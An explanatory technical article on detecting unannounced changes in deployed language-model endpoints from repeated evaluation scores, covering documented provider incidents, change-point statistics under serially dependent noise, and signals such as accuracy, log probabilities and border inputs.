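# Detecting silent changes in a deployed AI model from its evaluation logs: wild binary segmentation, moving sums and noise estimated at each segment length

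## Silent changes in deployed models and the logs that could reveal them

Most people who use a large language model send queries to an endpoint, the address through which the provider serves the model from its own servers. The system behind an endpoint can change while the endpoint's name stays the same. A silent change is a change in what an endpoint returns that the provider did not announce, whatever the cause. Developers, researchers and regulators tend to assume that an endpoint will keep serving the model they first tested, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that they have no practical way to verify this.

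One remedy is to run the same test on the endpoint repeatedly and keep the scores in time order. This record is an evaluation log, and each execution of the test, which adds one entry, is a run. If the model behind the endpoint changes, the average score may shift, and finding the date of that shift is called change-point detection. Many change-point methods assume that successive scores are independent. Scores from a live service often are not, and these methods then flag slow fluctuations as changes. Two scanning methods, the moving sum test and wild binary segmentation, can allow for these fluctuations if the analyst estimates the noise separately for each segment length. The statistical methods are established, but their combined use on AI evaluation logs is a proposal.

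### Documented incidents

The faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 are unusually well documented in public. One of them sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It lasted from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August, according to *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page that Anthropic updated as it investigated. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output of Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A compiler bug, also on TPUs, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

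Users were the first to notice the drop in quality. By late August, developers were sharing examples of broken or contradictory output on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, and some people speculated that Anthropic had quietly changed its models. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing fault began, and thanked users for reports that helped it isolate the bugs. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the postmortem, in which the company wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

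An outside customer in those weeks would have met an occasional bad answer among many normal ones, which is hard to tell from bad luck. Suppose someone gives Sonnet 4 a test of 100 questions on which it normally scores 80%, and suppose that a misrouted question is 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer. With 16% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points. But if each answer is an independent draw, chance alone typically moves the score of a single run by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. One low score therefore means very little. The average of 25 independent runs strays by only about 4/√25 = 0.8 points, and against that a fall of 3.2 points would stand out. (The 16% was the peak of one hour, though. At a misrouting rate of 1% the same assumptions give a fall of 0.2 points, which this test would hardly ever reveal.)

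The three incidents with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were much easier to see. Each involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of the user's text. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). On 16 May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok had also briefly censored some sources in February, which xAI likewise blamed on an unauthorized change (The Decoder, 2025). xAI blamed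 the third incident, in July, on a bad update. Anyone reading the bot's replies in May could tell within hours that something was wrong. Arithmetic scores in a log might well have stayed flat all day, and a log of xAI's programming interface (its API) may have held no trace of the change, because the altered prompt was the X bot's.

The same gap between product and API appears in the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported on 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that it had found three separate causes. On 4 March it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. A dialog box told users about this change, so it was not fully silent, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped an update meant to clear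 the model's old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause and fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but during the investigation Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and scores on one of them dropped by 3%. It removed the line on 20 April.

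None of this affected the API, so daily scores logged from it would have shown no change. To record the reasoning bug, a tester would have had to run Claude Code itself and leave a session idle for an hour in the middle of the test.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (29 July 2026) is a weaker case. It describes new ways of routing requests, rewritten kernels (the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic on its chips) and improvements to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check. The kernel work alone cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI did not report that any answers changed, and said it aimed to serve more text from the same hardware while preserving the model's intelligence.

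In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) run about a hundred short tasks on many models, most of them daily. In their trial from 20 to 28 July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached almost 75% on 26 July and fell behind two rivals again the next day. They suggest that changes OpenAI announced on X on 29 July may have worsened its performance. Nine days of scores, ending the day before the announcement, cannot support much of a conclusion, and noise alone could produce one high score followed by a lower one. In their main trial in August, they found daily fluctuations in every model but no consistent trend in any.

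One name can also refer to two models at once. From 6 August 2026, ChatGPT served an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI announced the change publicly, but a tester who missed the announcement would have seen it as a jump in the log. In a safety document for the same model family, OpenAI warns that it is "continually iterating" on its models and that a launched model's scores may differ slightly from those it published earlier.

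### The first measurements

Concern about such changes predates these incidents. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. One was to decide whether a number is prime, tested on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 gave in March, when its answers averaged 638 characters, but had mostly stopped giving by June, when they averaged 4 characters. On a second task, counting the happy numbers in an interval, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

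These large shifts are poor evidence of silent changes because OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated snapshots. Chauvin and colleagues object that they "were explicitly not the same version". Comparing two snapshots also leaves no change date to find, since the analyst already knows where one version ends and the other begins. Chauvin and colleagues later queried 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, but they had no record of the true changes to check them against.

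### Causes, and what a log can show

The incidents differ in what the provider changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists many ways a deployed model's output can shift, and these cover most of the cases above.

| Cause | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training, for instance through further training | GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, August 2026 (announced) |
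| Compression of weights | The numerical precision of the same weights, which the provider lowers to save money (quantization) | A suspected practice; none of the incidents above |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Grok, 2025; Claude Code, 16 April 2026 |
| Default settings | Options that apply unless the user picks others | Claude Code's reasoning effort, 4 March 2026 |
| Routing | Which servers handle a request | Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 |
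| Hardware and serving software | Chips, compilers, and the code around the model | Claude Haiku 3.5, 2025; Claude Code's reasoning bug, 26 March 2026 |

An evaluation log shows only that outputs shifted on one test, not which of these causes was responsible. Even whether the score rises or falls depends on the test. For example, in June GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which gives a score close to 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. On a test made up only of composite numbers, the same behaviour would have scored almost 100%, and the log would not have revealed the problem.

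The tester can also cause a shift in scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two ways of running GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same weights, on a set of puzzle games. The model scored higher when the setup kept its earlier reasoning and compacted long histories. A change like that halfway through a log would look just like a change by the provider, so the questions, settings and scoring code need to stay fixed for as long as the log runs.

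### A log as signal plus noise

The usual statistical model of such a log splits each score into two parts:

X_t = f_t + e_t, for t = 1, …, n.

Here X_t is the score of run t and n is the number of runs. The signal f_t is the expected score, which is the average over endless repeats of run t under the same conditions. The noise e_t is the random deviation from the expected score, and it averages zero. The signal is piecewise constant, meaning that it stays level between jumps. A change point is a run after which the expected score changes.

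A made-up log of twelve runs, with scores in per cent, has one change point, at run 6:

| Run t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal f_t | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Noise e_t | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Score X_t | 82 | 81 | 79 | 78 | 79 | 81 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 72 | 72 | 75 |

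An observer has only the bottom row and must work back to the top one.

The variance of the noise is its average squared size. The twelve squares add up to 26, so the variance is 26/12 ≈ 2.17, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.47 points. Correlation measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between neighbouring runs is about 0.35, found by multiplying each noise value by the next, adding the eleven products to get 9, and dividing by 26. Correlation between the noise in one run and the noise in later runs is called serial dependence, or autocorrelation. Noise is stationary if its variance and its pattern of correlation stay the same over time. Stationarity is an assumption about the endpoint, and a provider can violate it without changing the average score.

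Serial dependence is likely in AI logs. Chauvin and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a model's internal numbers vary slightly between identical requests, depending on which other requests the server processes alongside them and which chips it uses. If a test runs frequently, traffic and hardware probably change little between runs, so neighbouring runs would share some of the same random variation.

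Reordering the twelve noise values from the table and adding them to a constant signal of 80 can reproduce this problem. One such log is 81, 82, 82, 81, 81, 81, 80, 79, 78, 78, 78, 79. Nothing has changed behind the endpoint, yet the average of the first six runs exceeds that of the last six by 2.67 points. If the noise were independent with the same variance, the difference between two averages of six runs would have a standard deviation of only 1.47 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 0.85 points. An analyst who assumed independence would find a fall of more than three standard deviations and report a change. But neighbouring noise values in this log have a correlation of 0.85, and with that much correlation, slow waves of this size are ordinary.

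A detection rule's false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports at least one change in a log that contains none (statisticians call this the size of a test). Its power is the probability that it reports a change that did happen. For example, a simple rule for logs of twelve runs reports a change if the averages of the two halves differ by more than 2 points. The table below gives this rule's false-alarm rate and power for bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1.47, first with independent runs and then with correlated runs, where the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further run of distance.

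| Noise | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Power against a 3-point fall after run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.0 points | 2% | 88% |
| Correlated | 2.0 points | 10% | 80% |
| Correlated | 2.84 points | 2% | 55% |

Correlation multiplies the false alarms by five in this example. The analyst can bring them back down by raising the threshold, but then misses nearly half of the real falls. Setting the threshold well therefore requires a good estimate of how much averages of correlated runs vary. The variance of a segment's average, multiplied by the number of runs in the segment, approaches the long-run variance as the segment grows. The example is also easier than practice because the place to split the log is given. An analyst who does not know the date has to try many splits, and each extra split adds another chance of a false alarm.

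### Finished logs and live alarms

A rule for detecting changes can be used in a retrospective search or an alarm. A retrospective search estimates the number and dates of changes in a finished log, using the runs on both sides of each candidate change. An alarm tests for a change after every new run, using only the runs so far, and this repeated testing produces additional false alarms. The moving sum test and wild binary segmentation, in the forms relevant here, are retrospective.

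A tester who ran daily evaluations from July to the end of September would have had about thirty scores from the period of the Sonnet 4 routing fault and several weeks of normal scores on either side. A retrospective search could look for both the onset and the repair. An alarm on 10 August would have helped users more, because they still had almost four weeks of degraded answers ahead of them. But detection by then would have been far less likely, because the tester would have had only about five affected runs, from a time when a small percentage of requests went wrong.

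Short changes are hard to detect. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt was in force for four days, so a daily test of the product would have run only four or five times with it in place. The altered Grok prompt of May 2025 visibly affected responses for a few hours, and a daily test would have run once in that time or not at all. Methods that compare averages need several runs on each side of a change, so the testing schedule limits how brief a change they can find.

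## Which model outputs to record

The moving sum test and wild binary segmentation detect shifts in the average of a recorded number, so they are not suited to changes that leave that average the same. The choice of number therefore determines which changes they can find. Options range from accuracy on a hundred questions to the probability that a model gives to one fragment of text, and they differ in how small a change they reveal, what each run costs, and what access the provider has to grant.

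### Accuracy on a benchmark

The most familiar candidate is accuracy, the share of test questions the model answers correctly. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Let m be the number of questions and p_i the probability that the model answers question i correctly.

Suppose the tester draws m new questions from a large pool before every run. Each answer is then right with probability p, the average over the pool, and the variance of the score is

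p(1 − p)/m.

If the tester asks the same questions every time, the luck of the draw disappears and only the randomness of the answers remains. Answer i has variance p_i(1 − p_i). The score is the sum of m answers divided by m, which divides the variance of the sum by m². As long as the answers within a run are independent of one another, the variance of the score is

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/m².

If a model with an accuracy of 70% answers 100 fresh questions in each run, the standard deviation of one run's score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points. Now suppose every run uses the same 100 questions, and the model always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and independently has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. The average is still 70%, but the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.25)/100 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points, because only those last 20 questions add noise.

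The fresh-draw variance of 0.0021 is the sum of 0.0005 from the answers and 0.0016 from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score in this way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise, and points out that only prediction noise matters to someone who cares about one specific set of questions. That is the position of a tester looking for silent changes, who wants to know whether the endpoint still answers these questions as it did before. (Whether the model has become worse at mathematics in general is a different matter, and for that the choice of questions counts again.)

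Asking the same questions in every run saves a lot of time because fewer runs are needed to detect a change. The difference between two averages of n independent runs has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. For a 3-point fall to equal three standard deviations, n has to be 2σ², which is 42 runs on each side of the change with fresh questions and 10 with fixed ones. Asking each fixed question four times per run would halve σ again, from 2.2 points to 1.1, but would take four times as many model calls per run.

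A test with little noise can still be poor at detecting changes. If a model gets each question either always right or always wrong, the score has no noise, but a slight change in the model will probably not move it either. Suppose a change shifts the log-odds of every question, ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)), by a small amount δ. Each p_i then moves by about δp_i(1 − p_i). If S is the sum of all the p_i(1 − p_i), the score moves by δS/m against noise of √S/m, so the ratio of shift to noise is δ√S. In the example, S is 5, and a δ of 0.2 moves the score by 1 point against noise of 2.2. With a hundred questions that the model gets right half the time, S would be 25 and the score would move by 5 points against noise of 5, making the noisier test more than twice as sensitive to this kind of change.

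Popular benchmarks now contain few questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) drew 30 questions from each of eleven benchmarks and counted those that at least one of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 2 from MMLU-Pro and 8 from GPQA Diamond qualified, compared with 21 from the hard part of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems.

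A long test is also slow and expensive to repeat. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours per run. They estimated the full score from 100 questions. The estimate was off by 2.94 points on average when the questions were chosen at random, and by 2.65 when they were a fixed set chosen to span the range of difficulty. A fixed subset has a further advantage for finding changes. If it is always two points too easy, those two points cancel when the tester compares earlier runs with later ones. She and Lin put fixed subsets into use partly because they let developers compare results question by question. They also tried reusing old verdicts on questions whose results had been stable, which saves money but misses any new change on those questions.

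### Daily rank swaps in GardenBench

GardenBench is a daily test in which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ask models a fixed set of questions. They give the number of questions as 105 in their introduction and 102 in their methods, and their list of suites adds up to 107. From 17 to 31 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead on 17 August and GPT-5.5 on 23 and 26 August. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 also traded places from 24 August onward. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude from such fluctuations that "models may both progress and degrade post-deployment", but they do not check how much the scores would fluctuate by chance.

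The formula for fixed questions gives a rough answer. If each model's score has noise of 2.2 points per run, as in the example above, the difference between two models has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 3.2 points. A true lead of 1 point would then appear as a deficit in about 38% of runs, with no change in either model. With half as much noise, the order would still flip in about 26% of runs. Two unchanged models of nearly equal ability would therefore produce these swaps. The paper also says that, to save money, GPT-5.5 was tested weekly and GPT-5.6 Sol "bi-weekly", so there can have been only a few runs of each to compare.

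Some of GardenBench's scores depend on more than the quality of the answers. It counts a reply that takes over five minutes as a failure, and Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of tasks, so busier servers could lower its score even if its weights stayed the same. The scoring program also requires an exact match. Claude Fable 5 averaged 15% on decoding ciphers, while GPT-5.5 averaged 100%, and part of that gap may come from formatting. Anthropic's models often included reasoning despite instructions to leave it out, and the scoring program marked these replies wrong even if they contained the right answer.

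Running the full benchmark on all models costs about $50 a day in total. According to Chauvin and colleagues, an earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day for $5 and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

### Results for each question

An average can stay level while a model gets better at some questions and worse at others. Xu and Wu measured how often this happens when OpenAI's customers move from one announced model to the next. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the shift passed a significance test corrected for the large number of questions. In all nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark, some questions improved and others got worse. Four of them are:

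| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench (following instructions) | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

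Chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Xu and Wu shuffled the answers to each question between the two versions 1,000 times, and in every combination at least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed questions. However, they collected all answers from one model before starting on the next, so a change in OpenAI's serving during those two weeks would be counted as a difference between models.

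*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found the same pattern in small open models. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on 2,000 multiple-choice questions rose by 2.8 points, the net result of 306 questions that improved and 254 that got worse. Each version answered every question ten times, and a question counted as changed if its number of correct answers shifted by at least two. That threshold is lenient, because a question that a model gets right half the time typically shifts by that much through chance. But 84% of the changed questions shifted by at least four, so chance cannot account for most of them. The figures for a second pair, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, are less reliable, because the paper's numbers imply 591 changed questions in one place and 426 in another.

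Both studies compare known versions, so they do not measure how often silent changes have mixed effects, but their results are a reason to store the result of every question and not just the average. A tester can then keep a separate log for each subject, though these logs are noisier, since a quarter of the questions gives twice the standard deviation. The tester can also record how far each run departs from a reference period. Let r_i be the share of right answers to question i in that period, and let x_i be 1 if the answer in the current run is right and 0 if it is wrong. The tester then logs the average of |x_i − r_i| over all questions. Suppose that five questions out of a hundred fall from 90% to 10% and five others rise from 10% to 90%. The overall accuracy stays the same, but the expected distance on each of these ten questions rises from 0.18 to 0.82, which raises the average distance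 by 0.064. This measure can also miss changes, for example on a question with a reference rate of exactly 50%, where the distance is always 0.5.

Single answers are too noisy to show which questions changed. Xu and Wu found 457 changed questions across the nine combinations, counting a question again for each upgrade, and one answer from each version could not have established any of those changes. If each run records one answer per question, the evidence about a single question has to come from many runs.

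The scoring rule also matters. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average on IFBench fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under loose scoring, which ignores some formatting differences. The larger drop is a real loss for a program that has to parse the reply, but a person reading it would hardly notice. A tester who stores the full replies can calculate both scores later. If another AI model does the scoring, that model can change too.

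### Comparing whole answers

Many tasks have no single right answer. For these, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the wording of the answers directly. The tester collects two sets of answers by sending the same prompts to an endpoint at two times, or to an endpoint and a trusted copy of the model. A similarity measure counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. For example, if answers match at an average of 12 of 50 positions within each set and 9 between the sets, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, before rescaling. If nothing has changed, its expected value is zero. To judge whether 6 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the answers between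 the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of altered model, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints that served Meta's open Llama models. The test found that the outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

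In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had much less success with the same test. Its power against smaller models with compressed weights stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false-alarm rate of 5%. They also found large distances between different deployments of the same model. Even a real difference in wording may mean little for quality. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance accounted for only 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference (R² = 0.392).

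### Log probabilities of one token

Before it produces a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities on request. Recording them is much more informative than recording only the tokens. If the probability of a token falls from 61% to 54%, detecting the change at three standard deviations from the tokens alone takes about 900 sampled replies before it and 900 after. Log probabilities give an estimate of the token's probability in each reply.

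The method of Chauvin and colleagues from 2025 sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with the log probabilities. The numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the tester averages the log probability of each token over several requests before and several after a possible change. The statistic is the average absolute difference between these means:

S = (1/k) Σ |ā_j − b̄_j|,

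where k is the number of tokens, and ā_j and b̄_j are the earlier and later means for token j. If three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.62, −1.02 and −3.30, the differences are 0.12, 0.18 and 0.30, and S is 0.20. Shuffling the requests between the two groups again shows how large S would be by chance. (When a token drops out of the returned list, the method substitutes the lowest value on that list.)

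To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of deliberately altered models. It contains 58 variants of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some variants were trained slightly further, in some cases on a single example. Others had random noise added to their weights, or a fraction of the weights removed. The benchmark scores each method by its AUC, the probability that the method's statistic is higher for a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model than for one between two samples from the same model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

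Log probabilities reached an AUC of 0.915 (95% interval 0.864 to 0.958). Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions, question by question, reached 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944), and Model Equality Testing reached 0.670. The first two intervals overlap widely, so the overall figures do not show a clear lead for log probabilities over the algebra test. Their advantage is clearer for small changes. When weights were removed from the model, log probabilities gave good detection with about 0.1% of the weights removed, compared with 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for Model Equality Testing. Log probabilities also cost less than a thousandth as much as either other method.

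TinyChange includes no altered system prompts, changed default settings or misrouted requests, so it is only a limited guide to the incidents users have experienced. If a fault affects only one request in a hundred, 99 of every 100 log-probability queries will return normal values, however sensitive the method is to a change in the weights.

In their field study of 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues calculated S every hour between two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples (the moving sum test also compares adjacent windows). They flagged a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 values. This produced the 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on endpoints serving open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

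Even with a threshold as high as 12 standard deviations, nobody knows the false-alarm rate on these logs or how many real changes were missed, because there is no record of the true changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 detected changes was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the names of the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

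Limited access is the main obstacle to recording log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 of them (23%) returned log probabilities. A provider can also make these queries more expensive. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter.

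### Inputs on which two tokens are nearly tied

In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues published a method that needs only the text of the reply. It relies on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The model gives each token a raw score, and if only two tokens are in contention, with scores z_1 and z_2, the first one appears with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2)/T)),

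where T is the temperature. If the scores are equal, each token appears half the time at any temperature. Now let a tiny change in the model raise z_1 by 0.01. At T = 1 the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At T = 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, and the second token practically vanishes. If the first token had been ahead by 2 from the start, it would have appeared every time both before and after the change.

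Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with such a tie border inputs. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in the weights grows without limit on a border input, for almost every direction of change, but shrinks to zero on any other input. Exact ties should never occur in theory, but near-ties are common in practice because computers round numbers and a model's scores fluctuate slightly between requests.

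B3IT first sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature. It keeps the prompts that produce more than one reply, called border inputs, and samples each 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each and compares the replies with the reference. If each of the five has two equally likely replies, the probability that an unchanged model gives three identical replies to every one is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. A change that makes one reply clearly more likely than the other on all five inputs makes this outcome nearly certain.

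This procedure reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The next-best text-only method, a low-temperature form of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 persistent changes, each with at least four days on either side of the shift. That is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study, though the endpoints and alarm rules were different. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January, the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. This shows that the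 method can catch the replacement of a whole model, but it is little evidence of whether the other seven alarms were real or how well the method catches subtle changes outside the laboratory.

Using border inputs also requires the tester to control the temperature and see the first token. Xu and Wu report that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which they ran at medium reasoning effort, do not accept a temperature setting. Testers cannot see the first token if the provider hides the model's reasoning. Once a tie has broken, it usually stays broken, so the tester may miss a second change until they have found new border inputs.

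### Sensitivity and relevance

The costs in this table are those that Chauvin and colleagues calculated for hourly checks over a year at the prices of GPT-4.1.

| Recorded number | Access needed | Cost per year | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 fixed questions | Text of the replies | $332 | Gains and losses that cancel in the average |
| Model Equality Testing, 25 prompts | Text of the replies | $146 | Compressed weights in a small model |
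| Log probabilities of one token | Log probabilities | $0.14 | A change that affects only later parts of a reply |
| Five border inputs | Temperature setting and visible first token | $2.20 | A second change after the ties have broken |

The two cheapest signals are also the most sensitive to small changes in the weights, but they also react to changes that users would never notice. New chips or rewritten serving software can shift a model's raw scores slightly and break a tie without making any answer better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate such cases from changes to the model, because they think any systematic change can affect reproducibility and that providers should disclose it. That is reasonable for a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment exactly, but a company that uses the endpoint to summarise documents would get alarms that require no action.

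A one-letter prompt can miss changes that affect users. It would not have triggered Claude Code's reasoning bug, for example. Accuracy on tasks that resemble real use is a slower and more expensive signal, but a fall in it means something users care about has got worse.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log probabilities as a frequent first check, with a fuller investigation when the check detects a change. The tester also needs to run the benchmark's fixed set of questions on a regular schedule, even if only once a day, so that the investigation has earlier scores to show whether accuracy has fallen.

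## Why the noise level depends on segment length

A change-point method tests whether the difference between two averages is larger than noise alone would produce. If runs are independent, the noise level for segments of any length can be calculated from the variance of a single run. With serial dependence, that calculation is wrong by an amount that depends on how many runs go into each average.

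### Where serial dependence can come from

Server load is a likely source. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch grows when traffic is heavy. Horace He explains in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the programs running on the chips split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the result because computers round after every addition. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers, and sometimes a different token.

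Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the token with the highest score. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The experiment did not measure whether the differences persist from one request to the next, as they might if traffic changes slowly.

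Routing can also link neighbouring runs. According to the postmortem that Willison quotes, Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each needs its own optimisations. In the routing fault of August 2025, routing was "sticky" (Kellogg, 2025, *Anthropic full postmortem*), so a session that had reached the wrong servers kept going back to them. Some stickiness is deliberate. In prompt caching, providers save the intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. According to OpenAI's documentation, these results stay on individual machines for at least 30 minutes by default on recent models, or 12 hours if the customer pays more. OpenAI chooses a machine partly by its current load and partly by a code computed from the prompt's first tokens. A test that always opens with the same instructions may therefore keep returning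 to the same machine, though traffic above about 15 requests a minute can spill over to others.

The gateway OpenRouter similarly keeps related requests with one provider, the company hosting the model. According to OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching*, after a request uses the cache, later requests with the same opening messages go to the same provider until it becomes unavailable. A log of one model's scores could thus consist of long stretches from different providers. Testers can avoid this by specifying the order of providers, which turns off the sticky routing.

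Caching can also change the arithmetic. Suppose a program adds up its results in blocks of 32 tokens. A 128-token prompt with nothing cached takes four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are cached and the program handles them separately, they take three blocks and the 48 new ones take two, so the order of addition changes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about an open-source program for serving models, lists both batching and the cache as reasons answers vary at temperature 0.

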